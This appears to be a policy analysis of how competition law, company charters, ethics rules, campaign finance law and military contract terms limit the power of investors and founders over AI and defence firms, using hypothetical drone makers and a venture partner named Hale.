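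Suppose a venture fund owns 15 per cent of each of two drone makers, Alder and Birch. Alder has sales of $300 million a year, of which $30 million, or 10 per cent, compete with Birch's products. Birch has sales of $900 million, of which $27 million, or 3 per cent, compete with Alder's.

1. Both companies must be corporations with capital and retained profits of a little over $50 million each. Assume that they are.
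2. They must compete closely enough that an agreement between them not to compete would be illegal. They do, because they sell drones to the same customers.
3. Their competing sales must not be trivial. The law exempts the pair if either company's competing sales are below roughly $5 million or below 2 per cent of that company's total sales. It also exempts them if the figure is below 4 per cent at both companies. Alder's 10 per cent and Birch's 3 per cent are too high for any of these exemptions.

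The result then depends on whom the fund sends.

| What the fund does | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|
| One partner joins both boards | No |
| Two partners join one board each | No, in the government's view, but appeals courts have not settled the question |
| One partner joins Alder's board and another observes Birch's meetings | Probably, since the text covers only directors and officers, though enforcers object to some uses of observers |
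| One partner joins both boards after Birch becomes a limited liability company | Disputed, since the text refers to corporations |
| The fund keeps both stakes but has nobody on either board | Yes |

Investment firms usually send different partners to different companies' boards, so the second row of the table matters most. Under the government's theory, called deputisation, the firm itself is the "person" on both boards and the partners are its deputies. In 2022 three directors connected with the private equity firm Thoma Bravo resigned from the board of SolarWinds, a software company, after the Justice Department objected that the firm also had people on the board of its competitor Dynatrace. No court ruled on the matter, so the theory remains largely untested.

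The same is true of companies that are not corporations. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission stopped Quantum, an investment firm organised as a partnership, from taking a seat on the board of the gas producer EQT. The commission called this its first formal Section 8 case in 40 years. The case ended in a settlement, which does not bind courts in other cases.

Enforcement has reached other technology companies. Eric Schmidt, then head of Google, left Apple's board in 2009 while the commission was investigating the overlap. In 2023 two directors of Pinterest left the board of Nextdoor, another social network. Microsoft gained the right to an observer on the board of OpenAI's non-profit in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. Sharma cites a joint submission by the Justice Department and the commission to support the view that investors should not use observers to steer a competitor's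 decisions. Observers can still hear a rival's plans, so a ban that covers only directors leaves much of the risk of leaks.

The 2 per cent exemption also favours very large companies. Microsoft's revenue was about $245 billion in its 2024 financial year, and 2 per cent of that is $4.9 billion. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.5 billion. If Microsoft's competing sales had been below $4.9 billion, Section 8 would have let one person sit on both boards, even if Microsoft competed with everything OpenAI sold.

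Congress could extend the rule on shared directors to cover board observers, partnerships, and different partners from one firm who sit on competing boards. It could also measure the overlap between two companies by the smaller one's sales. Startups would lose some experienced directors, and Eldar and Grennan's evidence suggests that many startups benefit from sharing them. Even a stronger rule would hardly affect the investors that OpenAI and Anthropic have in common, because most of them have no seat on either board. It would matter more at weapons startups, where venture firms still regularly take board seats.

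### Putting an end date on founders' votes

Competition law does not prevent a founder from controlling a single company. The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which turns supervoting shares into ordinary ones after a fixed time. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents American pension funds and other large shareholders, wants companies to do this within seven years of listing. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that a founder's special insight tends to fade as the company and its market change, but the founder keeps the extra votes.

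The effect would vary widely between companies. With one vote per share, Mark Zuckerberg's 61 per cent of Meta's votes would have fallen to about 13 per cent. Based on figures from before SpaceX's merger with xAI, Elon Musk's 79 per cent of its votes would have fallen only to 42 per cent, which is often enough to win when small shareholders don't vote. At Anthropic, the founders' share of the general vote would fall from about 59 per cent to about 18 per cent if their special share expired, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still choose four of the seven directors.

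Seven years may also be too long for AI companies. A clause adopted when Anthropic listed would take effect in November 2033. By then, AI might have replaced many of the employees who can now restrain the company's leaders. But a shorter period would give founders less protection from shareholders who want quick profits, and a founder who expected to lose control might never list the company.

Independent directors limit owners less than the name suggests. Stock exchange rules require them to have no significant ties to the company, but a founder with most of the votes can still choose and replace them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, three of its six members were outsiders. By January 2025 it had ten members and only Altman was also an executive, and the CMA thought this might mean more oversight. But the earlier board lacked support from staff and financiers, and more outsiders would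 not have given it that support.

Public benefit status is also a weaker limit than the name suggests. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, directors must balance profit against other people's interests, but only shareholders can sue if the directors get the balance wrong. In a listed company, they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. Shareholders with that much invested usually want the company to make more money. The status therefore mainly protects directors who choose caution, by helping them answer investors who complain of lost profits.

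Former backers have trouble enforcing a mission too. Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose, and in May 2026 a jury decided against him because he had sued too late.

### The cost of keeping investors out

Mission trusts and controlling foundations protect a company from investors who would put profit before safety, but they do so by taking power from people who might otherwise dismiss a bad chief executive. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the chief executive is likely to do wrong.

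If a chief executive wants to skip safety tests to release a model before a competitor, shareholders may well approve, so a trust or foundation is the better check. If the chief executive instead spends billions of the company's money on a personal political project, shareholders have good reason to object, but they cannot stop it if a founder holds a majority of the votes. The most dangerous case is a chief executive who uses the company's AI to gain political power while the share price keeps rising, because only the trustees or foundation directors would be likely to object.

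Those people therefore need oversight too. At Anthropic, the founders and employees can jointly overrule the trustees. OpenAI's foundation is a charity, so state attorneys general can go to court if it neglects its purpose. This oversight is an advantage, but it depends on elected officials who may be busy, friendly to the company or hostile to it for political reasons.

Companies could reduce the problem by dividing the powers differently. Shareholders might get the right to remove an executive for serious misconduct but not to change the company's mission. Trustees might get their own technical staff and direct access to the company's models, so they would not have to rely on the executives for information. Both changes would make it harder for a few people to direct the firm. They would also slow decisions and make deadlock more likely, and founders competing closely with rivals will be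 reluctant to accept that.

### Public shareholders and public computers

A stock-market listing is the easiest way to let more people own part of an AI company, but it shifts little power when founders keep voting control. Listing does make a company disclose more, and Anthropic's filings revealed supplier contracts that outsiders could not have examined before. Krishnamurthy objects that public markets also bring pressure for profit.

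A public wealth fund would hold AI shares for everyone, including people with no savings to invest. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, though not specifically for AI. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public fund that would give every American a stake in the growth AI brings. At their listing valuations, 5 per cent of Anthropic and SpaceX together would be worth $160 billion, or about $470 for each American. If the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, each person would get roughly $19. The payment would matter only if AI companies grew to many times their present value, which is also when such a fund would be most needed. The fund would spread the gains from AI without changing who directs it. Either taxpayers would have to buy the shares or companies would have to give them up.

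The US government has begun buying stakes in companies it considers strategic. It took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In January 2026 the Pentagon agreed to invest $1 billion in the missile business of L3Harris, one of its suppliers. By July there was talk of government stakes in the leading AI companies. Sharma opposes such stakes, arguing that investors should bear the risk of their own investments.

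The more serious objection is that a government shareholder may concentrate power further. The state already regulates AI companies, buys from them and can prosecute them. Votes or board seats would also let it direct them from inside, without a law or a court order. Even a tiny holding can give the government this kind of influence. When Trump approved the sale of US Steel in 2025, the government obtained a single "golden share" with a veto over decisions such as closing plants. If officials had held a similar share in Anthropic in February 2026, they might not have needed to threaten the company over its limits on military use.

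Ownership would also give the government a reason to regulate the company leniently. If the state held 10 per cent of Anthropic at its listing valuation, a new safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the state $15 billion. Non-voting shares would avoid the first danger but not the second. Norway's national fund, which invests abroad, limits its holding to 10 per cent of a company's voting shares and leaves investment decisions to managers at arm's length from ministers. A fund that held shares in domestic AI companies would face much more political pressure, so it would need stronger protection than Norway's.

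Publicly owned computing would let universities and small developers train and test models without depending on Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and governments would not need to buy stakes in AI companies to provide it. This weakens the premise that only a few firms will have advanced AI. California's SB 53 also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The European Commission wants a €20 billion fund to help build as many as five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, though private companies would share in them.

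Public funding for AI computing is small beside what the leading firms spend. In 2023 a federal task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years for a national research computing service, or about $430 million a year. Anthropic's commitments for the twelve months from September 2026 are more than 160 times that annual amount. A public service on this scale could not produce a rival to Claude, but it could give independent researchers the computing power to test models for dangerous abilities and hidden loyalties, provided the companies gave them access. If ministers decided who could use the service, they could deny access to their critics.

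## Rules for officials, campaign money and military contracts

Competition law and company charters restrain investors as owners. An investor can also take a government post, pay for an election campaign or sell weapons to the state, and separate laws govern each activity. These laws matter to the last premise of the argument about unchecked power, because officials, legislators and generals can restrain an AI firm only if they do not depend on its owners.

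### When officials must step aside

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that they know affects their own finances. Giving advice counts as taking part. The same rule applies if the matter affects the finances of their spouse, minor child, general partner or prospective employer, or of an organisation where they work or serve as a director. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five years if the offence is wilful.

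The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) defines "particular matter" to include contracts, lawsuits and rules aimed at an identifiable group, such as meat packers. The term excludes a safety rule for every employer in the country and a plan to reform the whole health system, but it covers a cap on drug prices within that plan.

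Officials with a conflict of interest can stay out of the matter, sell the asset or get a waiver. For an ordinary waiver, the person who appointed them must decide beforehand, in writing, that the interest is too small to be likely to affect their integrity. An official's good character is not a valid reason for a waiver. The test is easier for members of advisory committees, who can get a waiver if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

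Section 208 also applies to special government employees, who are temporary experts. Those on advisory committees may work on general matters that affect their employer along with its competitors, unless they own shares in that employer. In an example from the regulations, an engineer who works for a missile contractor and owns $20,000 of its stock would normally need a waiver to advise on the next missile.

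People who are not government employees face fewer ethics rules. Independent contractors are generally exempt from the ethics laws altogether, according to *Special Government Employees*, a guide to the category. Committee members who openly represent an industry are not government employees either, nor is a friend who advises the president by telephone.

### An investor goes to the Pentagon

Suppose Hale, a partner in a venture firm, joins a Pentagon advisory board. She has put $5 million of her own money into the firm's $500 million fund and is entitled to a quarter of the fund's carried interest, the general partner's 20 per cent share of the gains. The fund owns 15 per cent of Alder, the imaginary drone maker in the example about competing boards. A Pentagon contract would raise Alder's value by $400 million and the value of the fund's stake by $60 million.

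If the fund has already earned its preferred return, Hale gets 1 per cent of the limited partners' $48 million, or $480,000, as an investor, and a quarter of the remaining $12 million, or $3 million, as a partner.

The carried interest matters more and is much harder to value. Suppose instead that the fund's investments are worth $620 million and that the limited partners must receive $650 million before the general partner gets anything. If the fund sold everything today, Hale's carried interest would pay nothing. The contract would raise the investments' value to $680 million. Under a full catch-up clause, the general partner would take all of the $30 million above the threshold, and Hale's quarter share would be $7.5 million. A carried interest that would pay nothing today can therefore give her a stronger motive to favour Alder than one that would already pay.

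The law recognises this motive. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interests Considerations* (2024) treats a stake in a fund, or carried interest in it, as an interest in every company the fund owns. Officials may ignore small holdings of listed shares, but not of shares in private companies. If Hale keeps her job, her firm's interests also count as hers. What she may do then depends on how broad the task is.

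| Hale's task | Does section 208 bar it? |
|---|---|
| Judge Alder's bid for a contract | Yes |
| Draft a rule that applies only to makers of military drones | Yes, since they are an identifiable group |
| Recommend buying more drones and fewer crewed aircraft | Unclear; it depends on how closely the advice concerns particular companies |
| Advise on the response to an invasion of an ally | No, until the discussion turns to particular companies or groups |

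The third task might make her the most money, because it could enlarge the whole market for drones.

The public would learn little about Hale's finances. As an ordinary board member with no other government job, she would file a confidential form. A full-time senior official files a public form, but it gives values in bands, and the highest band is anything above $50 million, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. For carried interest, the sample entry in the Office of Government Ethics' *OGE Form 278e* guide gives a formula and the words "value not readily ascertainable" instead of an amount.

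Other investors may not know what their fund owns. Until 2014 the ethics office told nominees to disclose the fund's holdings or sell their stake in it. Inside Political Law (2016) explains that the office then relaxed the policy and let investors without access to this information report only what they knew. Section 208 covers only interests an official knows about, so not knowing is also a legal defence. Hale could not use this defence because she helped to choose the investments.

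### Selling, waiving and waiting

Divestment removes the motive. The ethics office encourages officials to sell their stakes in funds that are still buying companies, because they would otherwise have to check every new purchase. But an official may be able to sell a stake in a venture fund only at a discount and with the general partner's consent, and may not be able to sell carried interest at all. The firm could buy Hale out for a fixed sum, but somebody would have to value her interest, and a firm hoping for favours might overpay. Full-time officials who must sell can postpone capital gains tax, but special government employees cannot. Compulsory divestment is reasonable for people who award contracts or write AI rules, but it is a lot to ask of someone who attends four meetings a year.

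Publishing such advisers' waivers and disclosures would be a less burdensome remedy. The law already requires agencies to release waivers on request, though agencies may withhold some details. NOTUS's *‘Huge Red Flag’* describes a waiver from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that omitted the official's name. NOTUS found only one other such omission among more than 16,600 ethics documents.

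A bill summarised in the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *SGE Ethics Enforcement Reform Act of 2025* (2025) would make most special government employees' waivers and financial disclosures public without requiring anyone to request them. It exempts advisory committee members without a leadership role, so Marc Andreessen's disclosure form for the Defense Policy Board would stay confidential. A House bill with similar aims had made no progress since its introduction in April 2025, according to congress.wiki's *SEER Act of 2025* (2025).

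Enforcement has weakened. *The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs*, an analysis for Campaign Legal Center (Dylus-Yukins and Payne, 2026), reports that agencies issued 249 waivers of the criminal conflict-of-interest rules in 2025, about twice the annual average for the previous four years. The increase does not prove that officials granted waivers improperly, because an administration that recruits more business people will have more conflicts to waive. But there were also fewer people to check the waivers, as the government lost 274 full-time ethics officials and the number at the White House fell from 18 to four.

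Dylus-Yukins and Payne also stress that the Justice Department declined to prosecute 94 per cent of the 141 ethics violations that agencies referred to it that year. This is weaker evidence of decline, because they give no comparable percentage for earlier years and the Treasury alone made 81 of the referrals.

Waiting periods address loyalty as well as money. If Hale left her firm, sold everything and took a full-time government job, she might still need permission for a year to work on matters in which the firm was a party. But Alder is a separate company, so she could judge its bid immediately unless she had sat on its board or had some other tie to it. An order by President Biden made his appointees promise to avoid matters involving their former employers for two years, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A useful waiting period for venture investors would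 also cover the companies their funds had owned.

Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a contract they personally handled, and senior ones may not lobby their old department for a year. Neither ban stops them from joining a venture firm and privately advising it on how to win the department's business. Extending the one-year ban would do little unless it also covered such advice.

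Since 1972, Congress has required advisory committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints, but not of financial interests. Three investors who disagree about China could meet this requirement even if they all own shares in drone companies. Agencies could reserve some seats for people with no stake in a supplier, such as retired test engineers, and publish dissenting advice. Hale would still have a conflict of interest, but some committee members could challenge her without losing money.

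Strict rules also have drawbacks. Congress created the special government employee category because it thought the government could not get the expertise it needed if temporary advisers had to give up their private careers. The ethics office similarly relaxed its policy on secret fund holdings to attract talented people. GAO, Congress's auditor, notes that public disclosure forms may require more detail than a review of conflicts needs, an issue that would have affected nearly 30,000 reports in 2024.

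Not everyone with technical knowledge has large investments. An engineer with a salary and some listed shares can sell the shares within a week. Founders, venture partners and startup employees with unlisted stock would find strict conflict-of-interest rules much harder to meet. The government can reduce the loss of expertise by asking conflicted experts to answer technical questions while others make the recommendation. It needs to be strictest where one person's advice is likely to decide the outcome.

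### What campaign law still forbids

Investors who stay out of government can still spend without limit on elections. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the government may not limit what corporations and unions spend independently of candidates. An appeals court soon applied the same reasoning to donations to groups that only spend independently, which made super PACs possible. In 2016, Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams compared states that had banned corporate election spending before the ruling with states that had not. They estimated that the ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning state house seats by about four percentage points.

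Several federal restrictions survive:

- Corporations may not give to federal candidates. In the 2026 elections, an individual could give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and the same for the general election.
- Foreign nationals may not give or spend money in American elections.
- A super PAC may not plan its advertisements with a candidate, because the law would then treat the spending as a gift to that candidate.
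- Federal contractors may not give to candidates, parties or super PACs. Their founders and investors may, so a ban on gifts from a weapons company does not stop its owners from giving.

On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court removed another restriction by ruling, six to three, that political parties may spend unlimited sums in coordination with their candidates, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026). The Associated Press' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on party spending in federal elections* (2026) reports that the limits had been in force for more than 50 years. Over the two-year 2026 cycle, a donor could give $7,000 to a candidate and $88,600 to a national party committee. The party can now spend all of the $88,600 as the candidate wishes, though the donor may not earmark the gift.

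Nobody could fully enforce the remaining rules during the campaign. The Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members to take most decisions. *Weeks before Election Day* (CBS News, 2026) reported in October that the commission had only two, so it could not act on the complaint about the Delaware companies that Leading the Future had paid. By 7 December it had lacked a quorum for 19 months, according to Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the Senate was due to vote that evening on nominees who would restore the quorum. Two new members would bring the commission to exactly four, so any one member could then block an investigation.

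### Campaign reforms that remain possible

Fuller disclosure is the safest reform legally, because eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld disclosure rules. Super PACs already name their donors, but a donor can stay hidden by giving through a non-profit, because the super PAC then names only the non-profit. The DISCLOSE Act, which has repeatedly failed in Congress since 2010, would require groups that spend on elections to name the large donors behind such transfers. In a 2013 experiment, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found that an attack advertisement by an unfamiliar group could do less damage to its target when viewers learned about the group's donors. The effect would probably be smaller in a real campaign, where voters may never see that information.

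Public financing gives candidates another source of money. Since 2017 Seattle has sent residents four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared Seattle with other cities and estimated that the vouchers raised the number of donors by about 350 per cent and the number of candidates by 86 per cent. Outside spending continued. In 2019 Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business group's campaign in the city council elections, and most of the candidates the group supported lost. The Supreme Court has barred governments from giving publicly funded candidates extra money whenever outside groups spend more against them. Vouchers could therefore help someone like Alex Bores run for office, but could not match an $8 million campaign.

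Stricter coordination rules would make super PACs more independent of candidates, as the Supreme Court assumed they would be. The election commission loosened the rules in 2024 by allowing candidates and outside groups to coordinate door-to-door canvassing. Congress could reverse that decision and require a waiting period before a candidate's former staff join a super PAC supporting the candidate. These changes would have little effect on a group such as Leading the Future, which can attack an opponent without any candidate's help.

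A limit on gifts to super PACs would affect the largest donors most. Maine voters approved a $5,000 limit in 2024, but a federal judge blocked it the next year. Campaign Legal Center wants to go further and overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. For that to happen, either the Supreme Court would have to change its position or three-quarters of the states would have to approve a constitutional amendment.

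### Conditions on military contracts

The Pentagon can protect itself more directly against a supplier's owners by requiring information, tests and technical access in its contracts. American law already contains some version of each safeguard, but some became weaker in 2025.

| Safeguard | Existing law | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of owners | Contractors with access to secrets report foreign stakes of 5 per cent or more | In March 2025, the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their real owners to a federal database |
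| Independent testing | Major weapons must undergo realistic tests before full production | In May 2025, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's central testing office from 94 staff to 46 |
| Open technical standards | Major programmes begun since 2019 must use replaceable parts with open interfaces where practicable | In December 2025, Congress dropped provisions on repair data |
| Reports to Congress | The Pentagon reports yearly on the cost and schedule of major programmes | New portfolio executives oversee groups of programmes, so reports on single programmes may show less |

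The 5 per cent threshold can miss foreign money in a venture fund. Suppose a foreign state supplies 30 per cent of a fund that owns 15 per cent of Alder. The state's indirect share is 4.5 per cent, just below the threshold. The committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks would not normally examine the investment either, if the state had no say in the fund and no access to Alder's technical secrets. The Pentagon should still at least know who the investor is, in case the money came with a private promise.

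In a 2019 law, Congress told the Pentagon to collect ownership information for most contracts above $5 million, including unclassified ones. Five years later, the Pentagon had not written the requirement into its contract regulations. The law generally exempts commercial products, so the 2025 order to prefer such products could mean more startups are exempt.

Britain publishes much more about who owns private companies, in a register that anyone can search for free. A company must list its shareholders and the size of their holdings, and identify anybody who controls more than a quarter of its shares or votes. If Anduril were British, outsiders could look up its main shareholders instead of guessing from press releases. British startups still raise venture capital under these rules, so publication does not drive all investors away. But the register would usually name a fund and not the foreign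 state behind it, so an American version for defence suppliers should also cover each fund's largest backers.

Independent testing addresses a different risk, that a weapon which impressed investors will fail in battle. In an operational test, ordinary troops use the equipment in realistic conditions and people outside the programme judge the results. The law requires these tests for major programmes, so drones that the Pentagon buys in small batches through prototype agreements may be exempt. Congress could require a test before any large production order. A startup with a year's cash might not survive a long delay, so the tests should be short and there should be funding for enough testers, but the Pentagon should still test drones before it buys thousands of them.

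Open standards reduce the power of a supplier that already has a contract. Suppose Alder charges $100 million a year for drone software and Birch offers an equally good product for $80 million. If switching suppliers costs $150 million in new equipment and training, the Pentagon would need seven and a half years to recover the cost, so Alder can safely keep its price. If the armed forces own the technical description of how software connects to the drone, switching might cost $30 million, which the Pentagon would recover in 18 months.

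AI makes switching suppliers harder, even with open standards, because two models can connect to a weapon in the same way but behave differently. The Pentagon would have to repeat its safety tests each time it changed models, so it would save money by keeping a second supplier's model tested and ready.

Congress would also need a different kind of report to notice that the armed forces were becoming dependent on one company. An annual report on each large supplier could list its total orders, the contracts it won without competition, its main owners and the estimated cost of replacing it. For secret programmes, the Pentagon could send this information only to the congressional defence committees.
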